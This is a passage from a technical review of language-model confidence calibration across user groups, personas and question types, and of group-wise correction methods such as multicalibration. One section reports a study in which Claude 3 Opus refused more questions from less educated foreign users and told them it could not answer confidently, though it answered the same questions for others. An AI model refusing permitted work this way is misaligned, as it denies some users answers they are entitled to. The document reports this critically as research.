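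Other results fit the objection less well. Psychiatric and substance use disorders are more common among sexual minorities, so orientation should matter more in questions on those subjects. But when four models answered 423 such questions, "homosexual" and "heterosexual" had similar effects, though a set this small could miss a modest difference. Some errors also make little medical sense. One biomedical model changed a correct diagnosis of osteoarthritis to gout. GPT-5.1 had correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to cirrhosis, but with "homosexual" added, it changed the cause to an HIV-related kidney disease that nothing in the case supported, and its confidence stayed high.

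Two examples can't show how common such errors are. Doctors could mark the questions in which sexual orientation cannot affect the answer, and researchers could then recompute the results for those questions alone. Testoni and Calixto say that deleting sexual orientation from patients' records would not be a good solution, because it can matter for care and models can often infer it from other clues.

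### Confidence when a model plays a role

Xu and colleagues told Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to act as a person of a given race, gender and age. The models then answered multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high school to expert level.

Xu and colleagues measured confidence with their own method, answer-free confidence estimation. The model estimates how many of ten questions it can answer, then answers them in a separate prompt. An estimate of seven counts as 70% confidence. Xu and colleagues suspected that answering a question interferes with judging the chance of getting it right, so they compared this method with a quiz prompt in which the model answers ten questions and then estimates its score.

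Without any persona, separating the two tasks lowered the average ECE over the nine sets of questions from 24.7 points to 14.5 for Llama, from 38.7 to 13.8 for Claude and from 17.9 to 13.2 for GPT-4o. (The Claude and GPT-4o figures appear to be swapped in the paper's averages, which makes GPT-4o's improvement over ordinary stated confidence look like 58%, when the individual results give 43%.) The improvement came mainly on hard questions, and the models became underconfident on some easy ones. The new method also gives a single figure for ten questions, so users cannot use it to decide which answers to check.

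On the same 100 open questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o was extremely overconfident with an ordinary prompt and moderately underconfident with the answer-free method. With the ordinary prompt, it reported 87% confidence and got 31% right. With the answer-free method, it estimated 25% and got 36% right. The paper gives an ECE of 6 points for the second result, which is impossible because ECE can't be smaller than the 11-point gap between the model's estimate and its accuracy.

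When Llama and Claude played people of different races, genders and ages, they were underconfident in every role. Both were less confident as women than as men, and less confident as people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than as people in between. Accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o's confidence relative to its accuracy was nearly the same for every group. The findings on race are harder to interpret, because Xu and colleagues say in one place that models were more confident as Asian people than as people of other races, and in another that most became underconfident in that role.

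All three models gave higher estimates for an expert than for a layman, again with little change in accuracy. To measure accuracy, the researchers told the model that it was the expert or the layman. To measure confidence, they instead described a person "A" with that level of expertise and asked how many questions A could answer. Expecting an expert to do better is sensible, but a model told to be a layman still answers as well as it can. The mismatch between estimates and accuracy is therefore as much a failure to play the role as a failure of self-assessment.

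The demographic prompts avoid this problem because they address the model as "you" both times. They show that a few words can change a model's reported confidence without changing its ability, which matters to developers who give their chatbots a persona. They cannot show that the model is less reliable for women who use it, or on questions about women. If women in the model's training text rate their own abilities lower than men do, an accurate portrayal would reproduce that difference, and a user who took the reported confidence as the model's own would be misled.

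### Pronouns and occupational stereotypes

Gender-bias tests often change only a pronoun, so the group is again defined by a person in the question. In "The doctor gave the nurse a gift since it's her birthday", the birthday is the nurse's with either "her" or "his", but a model that relies on stereotypes may switch to the doctor when the pronoun is "his". Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, built a set of 31,756 sentences about people's occupations and tested ten open models on it. Some of the sentences have a clear answer, like this one, and others are deliberately ambiguous.

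Their fairness score combines correctness with certainty. Certainty $c$ runs from 0, when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible occupations, to 1, when it puts everything on one. The model receives $D = c$ for a right answer and $D = -c$ for a wrong one. For two versions of a sentence, $A$ and $B$, the score is

$$U = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert D_A - D_B \rvert$$

If a model is right both times, with a certainty of 0.9 for "her" and 0.3 for "his", it scores 0.7, though a count of errors would show no difference. If it is right about "her" and wrong about "his", with a certainty of 0.9 each time, it scores 0.1. Wang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B scored poorly on their measure because it was highly confident in wrong answers, which a standard fairness measure based on error rates did not detect.

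This score measures whether a model treats the two pronouns alike, not whether it is overconfident. A model that answers both versions wrongly with complete certainty gets a perfect score of 1.

Sabir and colleagues measured calibration against human judgments of gender stereotypes, not facts. Annotators judged whether each sentence fitted a male or a female stereotype, and a model counted as right if it preferred the matching pronoun. Overconfidence on this test therefore means that a model's confidence exceeds its rate of agreement with the annotators, which is a different problem from being too sure of a fact such as a birth date. At least two of the six models tested, GPT-J-6B and Falcon3-7B, were also base models, so the study provides little evidence about chat tuning.

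The comparison between genders also depends on how researchers group the sentences. On the WinoBias sentences, Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of 0.438 when it preferred the male pronoun and 0.156 when it preferred the female one. When Sabir and colleagues instead grouped the sentences by the annotators' labels, the order reversed, with an ECE of 0.067 for male and 0.895 for female. They concluded from this second comparison that Gemma was well calibrated for male pronouns and badly calibrated for female ones.

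That second comparison would make even a perfectly calibrated model look biased. Suppose a model gives "he" 70% confidence in each of 100 sentences, and the annotators label 70 of them male. The model is calibrated, but splitting the sentences by their correct answers makes it look underconfident by 30 points on the male sentences, where it is always right, and overconfident by 70 points on the female ones, where it is always wrong. The model does favour "he", and Gemma apparently does too, but this bias in their choices is not evidence that their confidence is less reliable for women.

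### Accuracy for different users

Differences in how a model answers people with different traits come closest to what people usually mean by unequal treatment, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured only accuracy and refusals. In one test, they changed only the education and country in the users' biographies and kept hobbies and other details the same. The table shows the share of 1,000 school science questions that each model answered correctly.

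| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |

GPT-4's performance barely changed, but Claude did much worse for the less educated Iranian. A second set of biographies gave a similar result: about 80% for less educated Iranians, 83% to 85% for Chinese users and 92% for Americans.

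Llama's accuracy fell almost as far for the highly educated American as for the less educated Iranian, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of bias against disadvantaged users. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues used biographies adapted from those of real doctoral students, Llama got 89% to 91% right for all three countries. The wording of a particular biography apparently affected Llama's accuracy more than the user's country or education did. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy even rose from 44% without a biography to 50% for the less educated Iranian. With so few biographies per group, the effect of the group is hard to separate from that of the text.

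Some of Claude's drop in accuracy came from refusals. Averaged over the two question sets, it refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. In some refusals, it told less educated users that it could not give "a confident answer to this question based on the background you shared", although it answered the same question correctly for others. Refusals count as wrong answers in the table but are not confident mistakes, so Claude's overconfidence could have grown by less than its 26-point drop in accuracy suggests, even if its confidence in the questions it answered stayed the same.

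## Correcting confidence group by group

Most of the studies of place, language and demographic details measured errors in confidence without trying to correct them. Correcting the errors can make a model more useful, and it is also a way to test whether the differences between groups are real. Researchers fit the correction on one set of graded answers and measure the result on another. If a separate correction for each group works better than one correction for all, the differences must be stable enough to predict, because chance differences would not carry over to new questions. If it doesn't work better, the differences may still be real, because there may have been too few graded answers to learn from.

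### One correction for every answer

The simplest corrections replace each confidence $c$ with a new value that depends only on $c$. Temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues used on the probabilities of answer letters, also works on a single confidence:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $T$ is the temperature. Changing the temperature cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it, so this method cannot correct Mistral's confidence on birth dates, which was about 89% when only 6% of its answers were right. Platt scaling multiplies the logarithm by one fitted number and adds another, so it can lower 89% to 6%.

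Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It sorts the graded answers by confidence and fits a non-decreasing step function to the share that are right. If a model is right on 40% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence and on 30% of an equal number at 90% confidence, isotonic regression assigns both sets a corrected confidence of 35%.

All three methods give the same new value to any two answers that started with the same confidence, so they cannot remove grouping loss. They also keep the answers in the same order, apart from ties, so they don't help a reader decide which to check first.

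### Eight groups for Mistral and LLaMA

Chen and colleagues compared isotonic regression with a correction by group, which they call "reconfidencing". They fitted a decision tree to the model's top-layer representations of the questions, sorting them into eight groups with similar errors in confidence, and then fitted a separate isotonic regression in each group. For a new question, the tree picks the group, and that group's regression adjusts the confidence. The method doesn't require information about the subject's fame or nationality. With about 5,000 graded answers per relation, each group had about 600 answers on average.

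The table shows Brier scores on the other half of the questions, on the doubled scale where the worst score is 200.

| Model and confidence method | Birth date, single | Birth date, by group | Founder, single | Founder, by group | Composer, single | Composer, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, stated | 23.79 | 22.24 | 26.39 | 26.12 | 30.06 | 28.81 |
| Mistral-7B, stated | 11.14 | 10.95 | 17.24 | 16.97 | 34.10 | 26.61 |
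| LLaMA-7B, SelfCheckGPT | 20.59 | 19.64 | 23.83 | 23.13 | 33.94 | 27.06 |
| Mistral-7B, SelfCheckGPT | 10.25 | 10.21 | 12.21 | 12.01 | 20.27 | 18.98 |
| LLaMA-13B, SelfCheckGPT | 30.96 | 26.63 | 30.22 | 29.32 | 37.36 | 33.78 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, SelfCheckGPT | – | – | 23.82 | 23.61 | 31.42 | 29.26 |

Correcting by group did better than the single correction in all 17 comparisons, but usually by a small margin. In 15 of them, the single correction accounted for at least 88% of the total improvement, partly because the original scores were so bad. For example, Mistral's stated confidence on birth dates had a Brier score of 150.18 before any correction. The single correction cut it to 11.14, and correcting by group cut it by another 0.19. Even 11.14 is only slightly better than the 11.6 that Mistral would get by always stating a confidence equal to its accuracy.

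Correcting confidence by group helped most on questions about the composers of songs, as expected from their larger grouping losses. For Mistral with SelfCheckGPT, the Brier score on these questions fell from 24.17 to 20.27 with a single correction for all questions, and to 18.98 with a separate correction for each group. The measured grouping loss rose from 0.95 to 1.14 with the single correction but fell to zero with the group corrections.

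The Brier scores provide a check on those estimates. No correction can change the irreducible loss, so the Brier score minus the calibration loss should fall by as much as the grouping loss does. For Mistral's composers, this remainder was 20.33 before correction, 20.09 after the single correction and 18.85 after the correction by group. Correcting by group therefore lowered it by 1.24, close to the estimated grouping loss of 1.14. With Mistral's stated confidence, the remainder on composers fell by 7.6 and the estimated grouping loss by 8.2. This is good evidence that the differences between groups of songs were real. The rise in estimated grouping loss from 0.95 to 1.14 after the single correction was probably noise, since the remainder fell slightly at that step.

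Few groups were needed. In a separate test of LLaMA-13B on composers, the Brier score was 30.62 with a single correction, 26.52 with two groups, 26.01 with eight and 25.90 with 64. Splitting the songs into two groups therefore gave about nine tenths of the improvement that eight groups gave, though Chen and colleagues do not say which songs were in each group.

On four existing question sets, the correction by group slightly improved LLaMA-13B's Brier score for school science (from 50.16 to 48.65) and TriviaQA (from 51.43 to 51.00), but worsened it for TruthfulQA (from 38.90 to 41.36) and medical flashcards (from 29.62 to 32.58). Chen and colleagues conclude that their method suits questions about entities, such as people and companies, and not open-ended ones. Too little data is another likely reason for the mixed results. If half of each small set went into fitting, each of the eight groups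 had only about 50 to 60 answers. On all four sets, the calibration loss was higher with eight groups than with one correction, as expected if the separate regressions had fitted noise.

### Multicalibration when groups overlap

A decision tree puts each question into exactly one group. A question about an obscure Indian composer belongs to several natural groups at once, and correcting one of them can disturb another. Multicalibration algorithms deal with this by making many small corrections in turn. Detommaso and colleagues describe the basic version:

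1. Round every confidence to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. For every group and every confidence level, compute the gap between confidence and accuracy.
3. Find the combination for which the squared gap, multiplied by the share of all answers it contains, is largest.
4. Shift the confidence of those answers by the gap, round again, and return to step 2 until every error is within a chosen tolerance $\alpha$.

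In the running example, where every answer has 70% confidence, one step would lower confidence to 50% for obscure people and another would raise it to 90% for famous people. Each step would lower the undoubled Brier score by $0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.02$, so together they would reduce it from 0.21 to 0.17. Because every correction lowers the score, the process has to end, and it takes fewer than $4/\alpha^2$ rounds. That proof assumes the algorithm uses the true accuracy of each group. In practice it estimates accuracy from graded answers, and a combination such as "obscure Indian composers at 80% confidence" may contain very few of them.

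Detommaso and colleagues made three changes to reduce this problem. Their improved version corrects larger sets, such as all answers in a group with confidence of at most 80%. It fits a small Platt-style curve to each set instead of shifting the confidence scores by a constant. It stops when the Brier score on held-back answers no longer improves or the next set is too small. They tested both versions on four open language models, not all of them chat-tuned, using P(True) as the initial confidence score. The groups were clusters of similar prompts. The table shows average Brier scores on the ordinary scale.

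| Question set | Uncorrected | Better of two single corrections | Basic multicalibration | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

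The basic algorithm did worse than a single correction on all six sets. The improved algorithm was never noticeably worse than a single correction and at best about 0.003 better, so the prompt clusters added little.

Detommaso and colleagues also defined groups by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it requires high-school knowledge. These groups are easy to understand, but the extra questions add computation to every answer. The researchers then measured calibration on 16 MMLU topics that the algorithm had not used as groups. The improved algorithm had a lower error than a single Platt-style correction on all 16. Most of the differences were small, though on security questions the average squared error fell from 0.038 to 0.024.

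### Named groups in generated biographies

The best numerical evidence on named groups comes from Liu and Wu's *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024). They had Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct write biographies of 8,541 people who appear in a collection of real Google queries. A language model split each biography into claims and checked them. Liu and Wu took attributes of each person, such as sex, from Wikidata and formed 77 overlapping groups from single attributes and pairs of attributes.

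Their most successful method is a small extension of Platt scaling. It fits one logistic regression with an extra term for each group:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\Bigl(\lambda_0 + \lambda_1 c + \sum_{g} \lambda_g\, \mathbf{1}[\text{the person is in } g]\Bigr)$$

If a question belongs to several groups, their adjustments $\lambda_g$ are added together. With enough data, these adjustments make the overconfidence gap zero in every group, which is a weaker guarantee than full multicalibration.

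Liu and Wu fitted the corrections on 80% of the people and tested them on the rest, over ten random splits. The table gives the typical difference between confidence and accuracy in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference.

| Model and confidence method | All claims, Platt scaling | All claims, with groups | Worst group, Platt scaling | Worst group, with groups |
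|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, consistency | 1.5 | 1.2 | 24 | 8 |
| Llama, stated | 1.1 | 1.5 | 26 | 9 |
| Mistral, consistency | 1.7 | 1.1 | 24 | 7 |
| Mistral, stated | 1.8 | 1.2 | 27 | 8 |

(For stated confidence, they asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and averaged the ratings by their token probabilities.)

After ordinary Platt scaling, confidence looked almost perfectly calibrated overall but was off by about 25 points in the worst group. Some of that error is due to chance, because this was the worst of 77 groups. But a correction learned from other people reduced the error by two thirds. Chance errors in the test set would not have shrunk that much, so most of the error must have been a real difference between groups.

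The group terms changed the Brier score much less. For Llama's consistency-based confidence, it was 0.475 before correction, 0.152 with Platt scaling and 0.143 with the group terms. As with Mistral and LLaMA on the YAGO facts, most of the improvement came from the single correction. The group terms matter mainly to someone who asks about people in the badly calibrated groups.

A successful correction doesn't show whether group membership itself matters or is only correlated with something else that does, such as fame. Liu and Wu's main results also don't identify the worst group or show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident about it.

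Liu and Wu also tested a way to remove doubtful claims instead of scoring them. Conformal prediction sets a confidence threshold and removes every claim below it, so that a target share of biographies, such as 90%, contain no errors. The standard methods met their targets overall but missed them by up to 10 points on average within groups. Adding group information reduced these misses, but by less than it improved calibration.

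### Groups of similar questions and answers

Someone who mostly asks about geography needs a model's confidence to be calibrated on geography, even if it is already well calibrated on politics. Manggala and colleagues designed QA-calibration for such users. They convert each question and its answer into a vector with DistilBERT, a small language model, and repeatedly split the vector space so that similar pairs fall into the same group. Within each group, they sort the graded answers into bins by confidence and replace each confidence with the share of correct answers in its bin. The method needs no access to the internals of the model that produced the answers.

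Small groups make those shares unreliable, so a second version first fits a logistic regression in which every group $s$ has its own adjustments:

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma\bigl(B_0 + U_s + (B_1 + V_s)\,c\bigr)$$

$B_0$ and $B_1$ are common to all groups, while $U_s$ and $V_s$ are specific to each group. When a group has little data, the fit pulls its $U_s$ and $V_s$ towards zero, so its correction depends mostly on data from the other groups.

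On MMLU, Mistral's average error within groups was 0.532 when it stated its confidence in phrases. The error fell to 0.249 after ordinary Platt scaling and to 0.160 after the second version of QA-calibration. For Gemma, a family of models from Google, the same two methods reduced the error from 0.603 to 0.201 and 0.182, respectively. Even in the best of these results, confidence was still off by about 16 percentage points in the average group.

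The groups probably did not produce most of this improvement. Manggala and colleagues also tried fitting a single logistic curve to all the graded answers and then averaging its predictions in each group's bins. This version never uses any one group's accuracy, yet its error was 0.163 for Mistral and 0.181 for Gemma, almost the same as with separate adjustments. When the models gave percentages instead of phrases, the separate adjustments lowered the error by only about 0.01. The advantage over ordinary Platt scaling may therefore come mostly from how the methods divide the scores into bins.

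### Regions without preset groups

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar search for regions of overconfidence and underconfidence without choosing groups in advance. For each question $x$, they estimate the local error by averaging the errors on similar graded questions:

$$\hat{\delta}(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\,(y_i - c_i)}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}$$

The weight $K(x, x_i)$ is close to 1 for very similar questions and close to 0 for different ones. A negative $\hat{\delta}$ means that the model is overconfident in the region around $x$. A small neural network learns which questions count as similar by rearranging the model's internal representations to make the squared local errors as large as possible, which happens when overconfident and underconfident answers lie in different places. The training penalizes questions with too few neighbours, because otherwise the network would place every question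 far from all others and each chance mistake would form its own region.

In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the worse of the two kinds of region had a calibration error (a smoothed version of the ECE) at least 0.06 above the overall error. These regions contained 41% of the test questions on average.

A search like this can find regions in pure noise. To check for this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the outcomes in the training data and repeated the whole search 20 times for each of six combinations. The excess was larger with the real outcomes every time. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, it was 0.124 with the real outcomes and 0.025 with shuffled ones. For Qwen3-8B on a test of which reply people prefer, it was 0.135 and 0.063, so nearly half of that excess could come from the search.

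Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved overall calibration but often worsened it in regions where the model had been well calibrated. Adjusting each confidence score by its local error improved calibration in both overconfident and underconfident regions and left it about the same in well-calibrated ones. The benefit was greatest where the local errors varied most, and in several model families this variation grew with model size.

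Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested only base models, because base models' confidence covers a wider range. Chat-tuned models may have different regions. Four of the six combinations in the shuffling test were about which replies people prefer, so only the other two support the claim about factual questions.

### Groups based on how the model reasoned

Larger gains come from grouping questions by features of the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) applied the basic multicalibration algorithm to Qwen3-8B with two kinds of groups. One kind was based on the question's topic. The other was based on a language model's answers to questions about the written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or weighed several plausible answers.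 The table shows Brier scores on new questions.

| Question set | Uncorrected | Single correction | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

The single correction still accounted for 65% to 86% of the improvement. But using both kinds of groups lowered the remaining score by another 18% to 26%, far more than the prompt clusters did in the experiments by Detommaso and colleagues. Reasoning groups were more useful than topics on three of the four sets. Topics did better on PopQA, perhaps because its questions concern only a few relations, some much harder than others.

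Grouping questions by topic can be too coarse. After correction by topic, answers to computer security questions with 70% to 80% confidence were right 74.7% of the time, so they looked well calibrated. But among these answers, only 50% were right when the reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The percentages imply about 34 and 53 answers respectively, so both accuracies are rough estimates, but a difference of 40 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

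Using reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics on all four sets, compared with a single correction. A model's expressions of doubt apparently help identify its mistakes on many subjects, even though its initial confidence does not fully reflect that doubt. The method only requires that certain features of the written reasoning occur with certain errors, so the reasoning need not be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

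### Graded answers, new questions and access

Every one of these corrections requires graded answers, and the number grows quickly with the number of groups. Manggala and colleagues derived a bound on the error that remains after correction in any bin of any group:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log\bigl(2N/(b\,p)\bigr)}{2(b-1)}} + \nu$$

Here $N$ is the number of graded answers, $b$ the number in each bin, $p$ the accepted chance that the bound fails, and $\nu$ an allowance for errors in the grades. With 20,000 perfectly graded answers, 500 in each bin and a 10% chance of failure, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.08. The typical error would be smaller than this worst case. These answers fill only 40 bins, enough for eight groups with five confidence levels each. Using a language model to grade the answers makes more data affordable but increases $\nu$.

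*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) proposes training a second model to predict a new group's accuracy at each confidence threshold from only a handful of examples. The second model learns from many other groups and doesn't need the new examples to be graded. It was much better at finding a threshold that met a target accuracy than a method that used the grades of those few examples directly. Averaging over known subjects was also usually worse than the second model. The one exception was LLaMA-65B on MMLU with a target of 95%, where averaging met the target 99% of the time by setting the threshold so high that it kept only 2% of the right answers.

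Holding back data for group corrections is not always worthwhile. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran some 40,000 experiments on models ranging from decision trees to fine-tuned language models of 90 million parameters. They concluded that models that were already calibrated tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. Chat-tuned models seldom start out calibrated, so the finding may not apply to them. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that, on some tasks, ordinary methods such as isotonic regression gave better calibration within groups than setting data aside for a separate multicalibration step.

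Results outside question answering are more encouraging. *MCGrad* (2025) introduced a multicalibration method for very large datasets and applied it to more than 120 models on a company's internal platform. ECE improved in 86% of them.

A correction can also fail when the questions change. Detommaso and colleagues prove guarantees that hold only for prompts like those in the graded set. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) warns that a large shift in the data may require further correction. A developer who fits a correction on trivia has little reason to trust it on local news from Nashik. Fedorova and colleagues found that each of their corrections worked best on the question set it came from, though the corrections that used reasoning groups also worked well on the other sets. Their success on other sets makes sense if "the model hesitated between two answers"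 is a warning sign on any subject.

The choice of method depends on access to the model. The corrections by Chen and colleagues and by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use internal representations, which users of commercial chatbots usually cannot see. The method by Fedorova and colleagues needs only text, but the text must include the model's reasoning. Grouping by the question and answer works with any model.

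It is less clear whether automatically found groups help the demographic groups that people care about. Chen and colleagues found that their correction brought calibration curves by nationality and gender closer to the diagonal than isotonic regression alone did. For LLaMA, isotonic regression alone left errors at confidences above 50%, which the correction by group reduced but did not eliminate. Chen and colleagues give no figures for these demographic groups. Mistral's Brier score on birth dates improved by only 0.04, so any benefit for Indian and Chinese people must have been small on average or confined to a few answers.

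The method does not guarantee such a benefit either, since one of the eight groups can mix Indians about whom the model is overconfident with Americans about whom it is underconfident. Developers who want to protect particular groups have to name them, as Liu and Wu did, and work out which groups each question belongs to. That is easy when the question is about someone with a detailed Wikidata entry, but the obscure people about whom models are most overconfident may not have one.
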